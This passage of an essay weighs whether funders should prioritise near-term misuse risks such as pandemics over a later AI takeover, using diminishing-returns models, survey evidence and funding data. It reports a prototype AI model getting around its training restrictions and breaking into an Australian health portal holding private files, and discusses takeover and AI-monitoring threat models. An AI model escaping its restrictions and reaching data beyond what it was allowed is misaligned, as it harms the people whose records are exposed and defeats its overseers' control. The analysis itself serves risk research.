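Suppose each doubling of the work on preventing an AI takeover lowers the probability of takeover by five percentage points, so each extra unit of work helps less than the one before. If a pandemic permanently removes 30% of that work, the probability rises by 5 × log₂(1/0.7), or about 2.6 points. If the pandemic has a 20% chance of happening, the expected rise is a fifth of that, or about 0.5 points.

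The table gives the results for other changes in the amount of work. The second row assumes that a year's work is worth the same whenever people do it.

| Effect of the pandemic on work against takeover | Change in the chance of takeover if the pandemic happens | Expected change in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 30% permanently | +2.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Falls by 30% for two years out of ten | +0.4 points | +0.1 points |
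| Stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| Rises by half permanently | −2.9 points | −0.6 points |
| Doubles permanently | −5 points | −1 point |

With eight billion lives at stake, a rise of 2.6 percentage points amounts to about 206 million expected deaths, twenty times as many as the pandemic itself would cause. Even the temporary fall in the second row would add about 36 million expected deaths. In a world like this, most of the harm from the pandemic would come from its effect on work to prevent takeover.

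This makes a large difference to the value of preventing the pandemic. If the loss of work would be permanent, a one-point cut in the chance of the pandemic saves about 2.2 million lives in expectation, rather than 100,000. A one-point cut in the chance of a takeover saves 80 million, which is still about 37 times as many, compared with 800 times without the effect on work. So even on pessimistic assumptions, the indirect effect puts the pandemic first only if its probability is also much cheaper to reduce. If the cost per point were fifty times lower for the pandemic, for example, the indirect effect would change the funder's decision.

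If the pandemic instead doubled the work, it would save 400 million lives in expectation, forty times as many as it killed. A funder who counts only the harmful indirect effects will therefore overstate the case for working on the early risk. If the pandemic could either cut the work by 30% or double it, the expected effects cancel out when the cut is about twice as likely as the doubling. Which is more likely depends on how people behave after a crisis.

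### Would a poorer society care more about the next disaster?

A crisis can also change how much a given loss matters, at least when the later disaster is recoverable. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) asked how much of its consumption (everything people use and enjoy) a society should be willing to give up to prevent one disaster when it also faces others. This amount is the society's *willingness to pay*.

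Their simplest example has two periods, now and later. Society consumes one unit in each period unless disaster strikes. Suppose an epidemic is certain to halve consumption in the later period. (The names of the disasters are added here for clarity.) Consuming an amount C gives people well-being of −1/C, and nobody discounts the future. Losses therefore hurt more when people are poorer. Falling from one unit to a half lowers well-being by 1, while falling from a half to a quarter lowers it by 2.

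If the epidemic is the only danger and society does nothing, total well-being is −1 − 2, or −3. If society gives up a fraction w of its consumption in both periods to prevent the epidemic, total well-being is −2/(1 − w). These totals are equal when w is a third, so society should be willing to give up as much as 33% of its consumption.

Now add a war that is also certain and halves later consumption. If society does nothing, it ends up with a quarter of a unit, and total well-being is −1 − 4, or −5. Preventing only the epidemic gives −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. The war has raised the willingness to pay to prevent the epidemic from 33% to 40%.

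The war has two opposing effects on the willingness to pay to avert the epidemic. The epidemic destroys less in absolute terms, a quarter of the original consumption instead of half, but the people who lose it are poorer, so each unit lost matters more to them. Which effect is stronger depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The effects cancel when η is exactly 1, and willingness to pay rises whenever η is above 1. The formula −1/C corresponds to an η of 2, and Martin and Pindyck note that economists who study financial markets and whole economies usually put η between 2 and 5.

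On these assumptions, a society made poorer by an early crisis should care more about preventing the next one. But a realistic crisis would have a much smaller effect than the example's. If the war cut consumption by 10% instead of half, the willingness to pay to prevent the epidemic would rise only from 33.3% to 34.5%. Both disasters in the example also strike at the same date, so their order has no effect. The result applies to disasters at different dates only if the losses from the earlier one last until the later one arrives. Martin and Pindyck assume this in their full model, where disasters arrive at random and each lowers consumption permanently.

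The result doesn't carry over to extinction. As consumption approaches zero, −1/C falls without limit, so the formula gives no finite value for a disaster that kills everyone. The full model has the same limitation and works only if enormous losses are rare enough. Martin and Pindyck account for deaths by treating a disaster that kills some share of the population as equivalent to a drop in consumption at least five times as large. At that rate, a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count as the loss of all consumption. A funder can therefore use the model to conclude that a pandemic makes a later financial collapse or cyberattack more worth preventing, but not to conclude the same about a terminal takeover.

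*Averting Catastrophes* also gives a reason why early crises might rightly take resources from a later one. Preventing both the epidemic and the war is worth 60% of consumption, not 80%, because paying to prevent one leaves society with less to spend on the other. If each costs 35% to prevent, society does best by preventing only one. Preventing many small disasters can also make it less worthwhile to prevent a large one. In an example with η at 4, each small disaster costs 0.5% of consumption to prevent, and people would give up 1% to prevent it. When there are many of these, a large disaster that costs 5% to prevent is worth preventing only if people would give up more than about 8.7% to avoid it.

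This would matter if societies spent a large part of their income on preventing AI disasters. They spend far less than 1%, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well for projects that small, as Martin and Pindyck say. If a government busy with cyberattacks claims it can't afford to work on takeover too, it may lack staff or political will, but the work would not make the country noticeably poorer.

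### Does one worry crowd out another?

Attention is the easiest of these effects to study with surveys, but most of the research on AI tests whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is causing now, as critics such as the editors of *Nature* say it does. An early crisis would make a takeover more likely through this effect only if present harms distracted people from the risk of extinction.

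Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

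The headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance across the three experiments. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

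The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to support the view that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The data offer only weak support for this. In the first experiment, reading about existential risk also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, but in the third experiment the increase was only 0.12 points and was no longer significant after correction. It is safer to conclude that reading a few headlines about one danger does little to change people's concern about the other.

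A funder thinking about an early crisis needs to know whether news of immediate harms reduces concern about extinction. One group in these experiments read that kind of news, but the article's main text gives effect sizes only for the headlines about existential risk. Reading five headlines is also a poor proxy for experiencing a pandemic. And because the experiments measured individual opinions, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

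Philosophers have found similar gaps in the critics' argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into premises, including that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the paper argues that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. It adds that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. The same objection applies to the claim that an early crisis takes money from work on takeover, since the total available for AI safety isn't fixed.

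Better evidence comes from climate change, which many people expect to do its worst damage later than the crises that compete with it for attention. Psychologists have suggested that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that concern about the climate falls when other worries grow. Surveys after the 2008 recession seemed to support this. COVID was a much harder test. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain before the pandemic, in April 2019, and during it, in June 2020.

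Their concern about the climate barely changed. Their answers to three of four questions about its seriousness did not change significantly, and on the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% of them thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID, while 33% thought the opposite. They were almost evenly divided on which was the bigger threat to the United Kingdom.

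People still believed that climate change was serious, but they talked about it much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million UK tweets and found that the share including the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. For work on takeover, this drop in attention may matter more than what people believed, because a minister who still thinks AI is dangerous but has no time to meet about it won't pass a law.

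It is hard to say how far this applies to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession. Fear of an AI takeover is newer, so it might be easier to displace, as concern about the climate apparently was in 2008. Climate protests and the Australian wildfires may also have kept concern up between the two surveys. The wider evidence is mixed. According to the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, some studies found that worry about the climate fell during COVID and armed conflicts.

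Worry seems to accompany support for spending. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of attitudes to the coronavirus and climate change, found that people who saw either one as a greater threat were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it. The study can't show that fear causes the support, and public support doesn't always lead to funding. In September 2021, while COVID was still killing thousands of people a day, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics. Congress provided only a small part of it. If a pandemic doesn't lead to lasting funding for preventing pandemics, it seems unlikely to lead to much for preventing an AI takeover.

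### Can a small crisis work as a warning?

The most relevant case so far went differently. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached a section that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor.

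The political effects were larger. The government ordered a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Information Age reported that ministers plan a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report security incidents quickly, and are considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. OpenAI changed its behaviour too. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that one of the company's executives apologised to Australian parliamentarians and described new internal measures against rogue agents.

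Some of this work is directly relevant to takeover. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Such a rule would cover an AI that deceived its developers even if it never attacked a website. Independent checks could also reveal dangerous aims in a new model before a company released it.

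The breach may have had only a limited effect on Australian policy, though. Albanese was already pressing for AI safeguards, and Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, describes the breach as adding to that effort. Without it, Australia might have passed similar laws a little later. Much of the response is also still only planned. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation on reporting has no start date and creates no new duty for companies. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had reported in September that new AI laws might begin in 2027, which could be late on Christiano's estimates. None of the leading AI developers is based in Australia, so its regulator would have limited power over how they train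 their models.

Even so, the breach probably increased work against takeover while doing very little harm. It was itself a case of misalignment, so officials naturally responded with rules about misaligned AI. It was also small enough that dealing with it didn't use up the people and money those rules would need.

A pandemic that a terrorist created with AI would have neither feature. Governments would probably respond to this misuse with controls on laboratories, checks on who buys synthetic DNA and limits on what AI models tell people about viruses. Most of these measures, though sensible, would do little to stop an AI with aims of its own, and they would leave officials little time for anything else. A large cyberattack would fall in between. If an AI agent carried it out without instructions, it would be a much stronger warning than the Medicare breach, but if criminals were behind it,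 people might see it as an ordinary crime with better tools.

A funder should therefore expect a severe misuse disaster, such as a pandemic, to reduce work on preventing AI takeover for a while, and a small misalignment incident to increase it. The expected reduction makes preventing pandemics somewhat more valuable, but funding researchers' salaries several years in advance would protect the work more directly, because they could continue through a pandemic even if everyone else's budgets and attention shifted.

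## Does extra work achieve more against the earlier risk?

The last section assumed that each doubling of the work against AI takeover lowers its probability by the same amount. If so, an extra researcher achieves more in a small field than in a large one. People will usually have done less work on a danger if it arrives soon, so even someone who doesn't discount the future and doesn't think the early disaster would make the later one worse has a reason to prioritise the earlier of two risks.

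### Why each extra year of work achieves less

We can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop. But nobody knows, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much research it would take to make a superintelligent AI reliably do what its developers intend.

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a simple way to estimate what extra work achieves on such a problem. Suppose solving it takes a fixed amount of work, D. In an invented example, D is between 100 and one million researcher-years. That range covers four tenfold steps (100 to 1,000, then 1,000 to 10,000, and so on), and someone who has no idea of the scale might give each step a 25% chance of containing D. The chance of success is then 25% after 1,000 researcher-years and 50% after 10,000. The first 25 percentage points take 900 researcher-years beyond the initial 100,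 and the next 25 take another 9,000.

In general, if D lies between x and y, the chance of success after z units of work is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Each doubling of z adds the same amount, 7.5 percentage points in the example. One more unit adds about 1/(z × w), where w is ln(y/x) and measures how uncertain people are about the difficulty. Another researcher-year adds 0.011 percentage points in a field with a total of 1,000 researcher-years, and a tenth as much in a field with 10,000.

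Like neglectedness, the total depends on all the work anyone will do before the deadline. If other people will do 10,000 researcher-years in time, an extra year changes the outcome only if D lies between 10,000 and 10,001. This is true whether the extra year comes first or last.

This logarithmic rule is an approximation for people who know very little about D. The article's rough test is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, researchers can rule out the easiest possibilities, which raises the estimated value of the next year from 0.011 to 0.014 points. Someone who suspects that the problem can't be solved should multiply the result by the chance that it can.

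The logarithmic rule doesn't work well for tasks that people already know how to do. Much of the work against misuse is of this kind, such as fixing known flaws in hospital software or storing masks for a pandemic. The tenth warehouse of masks may protect nearly as many people as the ninth, so the rule could make an extra dollar look less useful than it is, at least until the job is finished. The rule suits alignment research better, and perhaps also the search for a vaccine against viruses nobody has seen yet.

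### Comparing an early deadline with a late one

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the rule to compare two possible time frames for the same danger. He asked how people should divide AI safety work between a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrives by 2035 and one in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085.

The value of an extra unit of work on either scenario is the probability, p, that it happens, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit makes the difference. Under the logarithmic rule, that chance is proportional to n/r. Here r is all the work that people will do before the deadline, and n is the relevance of work done today, since work on a distant danger may miss its target. Dividing one value by the other gives

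v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

The last ratio has the later scenario on top because a larger total makes each unit worth less.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs. A group discussion produced eight estimates of the probability ratio, and five people estimated each of the other inputs. The last row of the table is from a different model, described below.

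| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done up to 2015, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the later scenario was between four and five times as likely. Most of this advantage comes from the tenfold difference in total work. If the later scenario were going to receive only three times as much work as the early one, extra work on each would have been about equally valuable.

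The result is sensitive to the estimates, which vary widely. Combining the lowest figure in each of the first three rows gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Perhaps no single colleague held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

Using a field's average expected size to estimate r can also be misleading. Suppose research on takeover is equally likely to end up with 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. The average is 50,500. But an extra year would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller field, so its average value is the same as in a field of about 2,000 researcher-years. A planner who used the average size would underestimate the value of an extra year by a factor of about 25. When planners are unsure how much research others will do, they should give more weight to the possibility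 that others will do little.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would neglect early scenarios for fear of looking foolish, as someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance almost certainly will. He acknowledged an opposite bias, because people like problems to be close and concrete. The fear of looking foolish probably won't keep people from working on cyberattacks, which are already happening, but it might well keep them from preparing for a takeover by 2028.

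### What if work attracts more work?

The calculation above assumes that a new researcher does not affect how many others follow. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that fields grow mainly because of the work already done in them.

Say that a field has done h units of work so far, and that the total grows exponentially at a rate g. After T years it will be h × e to the power gT. An extra unit today makes it (h + 1) × e to the power gT. The logarithm of the total therefore rises by ln(1 + 1/h), or roughly 1/h, whatever T is. In a field with 100 researcher-years behind it, one more raises the total by 1% at every later date, and under the logarithmic rule a 1% increase is worth the same in a field of any size. The deadline no longer matters. The ratio becomes

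v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon),

which is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, with the median estimates. On this model, work on the later scenario was worth about one and a half times as much.

The growth model favours the later scenario too much, because no field can grow exponentially for 50 years. The direct model favours the early one too much, because good research does attract other researchers. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere in between and drew only weak conclusions. He thought that neither scenario should be ignored, that an unusually good project on one would often beat a typical project on the other, and that AI safety should probably shift somewhat towards early scenarios. He also concluded that anyone working on the later scenario should choose work that draws other people in, because most of the value of their work comes from doing so.

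### From two dates to two dangers

Cotton-Barratt's figure of three to one can't tell a funder whether to work on an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover, because it compares early AI with late AI. His appendix does generalise the formula to any two existential risks, A and B:

v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × c(A)/c(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A).

Each probability is the chance that people will have to face that risk, so it already allows for pre-emption. The new term, c, reflects how uncertain people are about the difficulty. If one problem's difficulty could span three orders of magnitude and the other's could span six, an extra unit of work is twice as likely to be decisive on the first. Cotton-Barratt didn't expect c to make much more than this twofold difference.

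The formula leaves out the size of the loss because both risks are existential. To compare an existential risk with a recoverable crisis, a funder also has to multiply by the ratio of their losses. For the last section's pandemic and takeover, that ratio is 1 to 800. If every other ratio were 1, apart from the amount of work each risk receives, takeover would need to receive 800 times as much work as the pandemic before an extra year of work on the pandemic did more good.

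Most of the research that people do to prepare for AI by 2035 will still be useful if AI comes in 2050, and they will have another fifteen years to add to it. The later scenario is therefore almost certain to receive more work. This doesn't necessarily hold for two different dangers, such as a pandemic and a takeover, because one field may have started decades earlier than the other.

The table shows how much a later deadline can matter. In each row, a field does one unit of work in its first year and grows at a constant rate.

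| Yearly growth | Total after 3 years | Total after 10 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 26 | 7 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 113 | 24 |
| 100% | 7 | 1,023 | 146 |

If two fields start at the same size and grow 20% a year, a risk that arrives in ten years receives about seven times as much work as one that arrives in three. But if the field working on the earlier risk starts out ten times as large, it will do 36 units of work before its deadline while the other does 26, so the later risk is more neglected. A funder therefore needs to know the size of both fields as well as the dates.

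### What more time makes possible

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, replies to arguments like Cotton-Barratt's. *AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, which here is the ability to do all AI research and development without people. The paper compares three possible dates for this, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It sets aside how likely each date is and compares their *leverage*, meaning how much good people could do if that date turned out to be right. Like Cotton-Barratt, it compares dates for one danger rather than two different dangers.

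Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover, but thinks people who make this argument overlook what extra years make possible. The effective altruism community has grown by about 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by two to six over eight years. Researchers could train others, test ideas and discard the bad ones. The world would also have eight more years of science and philosophy to draw on.

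Growth in a donor's resources is less of an advantage if other people's resources are growing as well. Under the logarithmic rule, a donor's effect depends on their share of the total. Someone whose money grows sixfold by 2035, while the total work grows tenfold, will achieve only 60% as much with it as they would have at the start. The field's growth is still very good for the world, but it reduces the effect of each person's contribution.

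Forethought's more original argument is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, and how good it is might depend on the date. Two contributors, identified as Mia and Will, estimated the value of a future without takeover on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

| Full automation of AI research | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
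| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each figure is a product of four probabilities. For 2027, Mia gave a 76% chance that no tiny group seizes nearly all the world's resources, 97% that people avoid other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and great-power war, 57% that enough of those in charge have good values, and 50% that they then avoid major mistakes in working out what to aim for. Both contributors thought a very early date made an extreme concentration of power in the United States more likely, and a late date made China more likely to lead.

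On Mia's numbers, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% more than preventing one in 2027 (0.27 versus 0.21). On Will's, it is worth 54% more. If the two dates are equally likely, a researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 should concentrate on 2027 only if they could lower the risk for that date by more than about 1.3 points on Mia's numbers, or 1.5 on Will's.

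Forethought admits that these thresholds rest on guesses, and that estimating on a different day could have put the best futures in 2027. Mia's figure for that year is nearly five times Will's, mostly because she gave a much higher chance that people in charge would have good values. Still, both thresholds are much smaller than a tenfold difference in how much work each scenario receives. They also matter only to people who care about the quality of the long-term future, so someone who mainly wants to save the eight billion people alive today has little reason to use them.

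Forethought advises researchers and policymakers who already know the field to focus on the earlier dates, because they could start at once and could plausibly meet the 29 to 54% bar. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively by the end of 2027, when new organisations would have had no time to hire and train people. By 2035, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research under human control. Forethought suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, might do best to plan for 2045.

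Some of this also applies when comparing two different risks. Suppose a pandemic is likely within three years and an AI takeover within ten. A virologist who can start now is well suited to work on the pandemic risk, while a billion dollars that would take five years to spend is better suited to the takeover risk. The comparison works less well for staff than for money, since few virologists could switch to AI alignment.

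### The case for acting on short timelines anyway

In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, responded to Toby Ord's recommendation to plan for a wide range of dates by arguing that most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt accepted much of what Ord said but thought that early scenarios offered more leverage, partly because they are neglected. Work is also easier to aim at a world much like today's, and people may think more practically about a danger that is close. He also expects short timelines to be riskier, which for most kinds of work means there is more to gain.

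An older online discussion, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, suggests that people worried about safety may have better access to the developers of transformative AI if it comes soon. People can already guess which companies would build it, and some of those worried about safety work there. If it comes later, a government or a less sympathetic company might build it. Forethought makes the same observation, and expects safety-minded people to lose further influence if the leading projects move to China.

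Greenblatt's point about risk is obviously true at the extremes, because nobody can remove ten percentage points from a 2% risk. But under the logarithmic rule, a high risk makes extra work more valuable only when it comes from too little work, not from a harder problem. In the earlier example, a field that does 1,000 researcher-years of work has a 75% chance of failing, and one more researcher-year adds 0.011 percentage points to its chance of success. If the field does only 300, its chance of failing rises to 88% and an extra researcher-year adds 0.036 points. If it does 1,000 but the difficulty could be as high as 100 million, its chance of failing is 83% and an extra researcher-year adds only 0.007 points.

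Both causes probably apply to early AI. People will have had less time to work on its risks, which supports Greenblatt's view. But progress may be faster on short timelines, and Forethought notes that this would weaken some of the most promising safety methods, in which developers use older, trusted AI models to monitor newer ones. That would make the problem harder and each year of work less likely to solve it.

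Greenblatt's probabilities are a stronger reason to focus on early dates. He put roughly a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Cotton-Barratt used a slightly different milestone, but anyone who shares Greenblatt's view should think AI at least as likely to arrive before 2035 as after it. That raises the probability ratio from 0.22 to at least 1. With the other median inputs from 2015 unchanged, the direct model favours the early scenario by at least 15 to 1, and even the growth model favours it by at least 3 to 1.

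Those other inputs are surely out of date too. Far more people take early AI seriously now than in 2015, so the early scenario may no longer be as neglected relative to the later one. Ord suspects that the AI safety community is already hedging strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it. But if the later scenario really has received three times as much work, the growth model favours early work even when the early scenario is only a third as likely as the later one. If the two have received equal work, the early scenario has to be at least as likely as the later one, which it is on Greenblatt's estimates.

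The objection he takes most seriously is that a large share of the work should go to improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, and that this is easier with more time. He doesn't agree with either claim but says he is very uncertain. A funder who does agree could reasonably aim takeover research at early dates and the other work at later ones.

### Is the earlier risk the neglected one?

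The argument from diminishing returns favours misuse over takeover only if misuse will receive less work before it must be dealt with. The largest charitable funder in both areas is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports these figures:

| Grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
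| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In 2024 and 2025, AI safety received more than five times as much funding as biosecurity, and funding for both roughly doubled from one year to the next. Over the three years, AI safety received about $1.5 billion and biosecurity about $245 million. If nobody else were spending money on either problem, and the two were equally uncertain, an extra dollar would be about six times as likely to be decisive in biosecurity. This difference would matter a great deal in choosing between two terminal risks, but it would do little to offset the 800-fold difference in deaths between an ordinary pandemic and a takeover.

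The two categories don't match misuse and misalignment exactly. Coefficient Giving's AI grants include security work, which can protect against criminals as well as rogue AI. Its biosecurity grants are a closer match for misuse. In 2026 it invited proposals to prevent engineered biological threats and improve the response to them, partly because AI could make biological weapons easier to develop.

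Other funders are growing just as quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven, with total giving of about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in this area in 2025, and the bulletin puts its 2026 giving at $250 million. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because one funder gives to another. It also doesn't separate work on misuse from work on misalignment. Macroscopic, a Swiss charity that plans to give $100 million in 2026, names AI misuse as one of its three AI safety priorities.

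Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he says the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He points out that many large companies can spend heavily on protecting their own computers, and that AI companies are spending substantial sums on making their models safe. The foundation therefore intends to help organisations that can't afford good cyber defences, and to support independent testing of models.

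Counting only charities would thus make cyberattacks look far more neglected than they are. Another security engineer at a large bank joins an enormous effort, while one at a small hospital may be the only person there who knows how to respond to an AI-assisted attack. Governments also prepare for pandemics. The White House proposed a $65 billion pandemic plan, and although Congress never funded most of it, even 1% would have been $650 million, ten times what Coefficient gave to biosecurity in 2025. Much of this public money is meant for natural outbreaks, but better vaccines and earlier detection would help against engineered ones too.

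Governments are also important funders of AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) finds that they overtook philanthropists around 2023, and lists $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency. But it counts only grants that it could list individually, and its total for 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million. Coefficient alone reports giving more than that in 2025, so the claim about philanthropists is doubtful. The same history records that the British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025, which suggests that the government now takes more interest in deliberate attacks.

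Money is also an imperfect measure of work, because the amount of research seems to be growing more slowly than budgets. By one count, the number of people working full-time at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year, while Coefficient's AI grants more than doubled in 2025. The count leaves out many academics and includes people working on misuse as well as misalignment.

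Published research gives little sign that computer scientists neglect misuse. Of 2,328 AI safety papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, about a third dealt with safeguards, attempts to make models misbehave, or resistance to such attempts, all of which help to prevent misuse. Only 43 were mainly about AI systems that scheme against their developers or ways to contain them, although hundreds more covered alignment training and how to understand what happens inside a model. Three were about biological risk. Biologists usually publish elsewhere, so the gap in biological-risk research is smaller than this count suggests, but few machine-learning researchers seem to be working on that risk.

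Engineered pandemics are therefore a better candidate for a neglected early risk than cyberattacks, and an unusually early takeover may be better still. If the amount of work done each year kept doubling, 146 times as much work would be done before a takeover in ten years as before one in three. Anyone who thinks, like Christiano, that a takeover within three years is a serious possibility should regard that scenario as neglected, however much money AI safety may receive by 2036.

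AI safety may receive much more money in the future. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that new philanthropic wealth could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would roughly double the AI safety funding expected for 2026. Each extra dollar spent on preventing a distant takeover would then achieve less. But the money may never come. Extra work is worth much more in a small field, so even a modest chance that the field stays small keeps the value of today's work fairly high.

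Coefficient says that staff time is currently the main limit on its grantmaking. It would rather fund a project today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away hundreds of millions of dollars and, according to the bulletin, has two people working on it. A small donor's extra dollar may therefore only pay for something a larger funder would have paid for anyway. People who can start a good biosecurity organisation, or judge which ones deserve money, are much harder to replace.

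## How much value does work lose when the danger is still far off?

Work done long before a danger arrives is often misdirected, because people can't yet see what form the danger will take or what would prevent it. Ord (2014) called this problem *nearsightedness* in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. A researcher hired today to prevent an AI takeover in 2036, for example, has to guess what the most capable systems will look like by then, while an engineer who protects hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks can study last month's attacks.

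Ord gives the example of someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers were about to do the same work anyway, or that regulation was a better approach. She acted reasonably on what she knew, but she could have achieved more by doing the work later. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, partly because people will build tools that make the research easier.

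He didn't explain how he reached that figure, but it doesn't require extreme assumptions. Suppose the researcher has an even chance of picking the right risk, an even chance of picking the right part of it, and an even chance that nobody else would have done the work. Then an eighth of the value remains, or a sixteenth if later tools would also halve the effort. If each of those three chances is 80% instead, and later tools don't reduce the effort, about half the value remains. The estimates Cotton-Barratt collected from his Oxford colleagues a year later imply a smaller loss, at most a factor of three.

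Ord was asking when to work on reducing existential risk, not which risk to work on. In a choice between an early pandemic and a late takeover, nearsightedness mainly lowers the value of specific work on the takeover. If that work loses nine-tenths of its value by coming too early, and work on the pandemic loses nothing, the 800-fold difference in deaths counts as only an 80-fold difference. The loss is much smaller if the takeover is actually close. A system able to take over in 2028 would probably resemble today's models, which researchers can experiment on.

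### Which work is worth more when it comes early?

Ord described four effects that counteract nearsightedness. One is that changing course helps more the sooner people do it. A movement that trains 100 specialists a year for the wrong danger will have 200 people to retrain if it notices after two years, and 1,000 if it notices after ten. Self-improvement is also more valuable when it happens early. A degree is worth more at 22 than at 60 because the graduate has longer to use it, and an organisation that makes itself less likely to collapse benefits every year afterwards.

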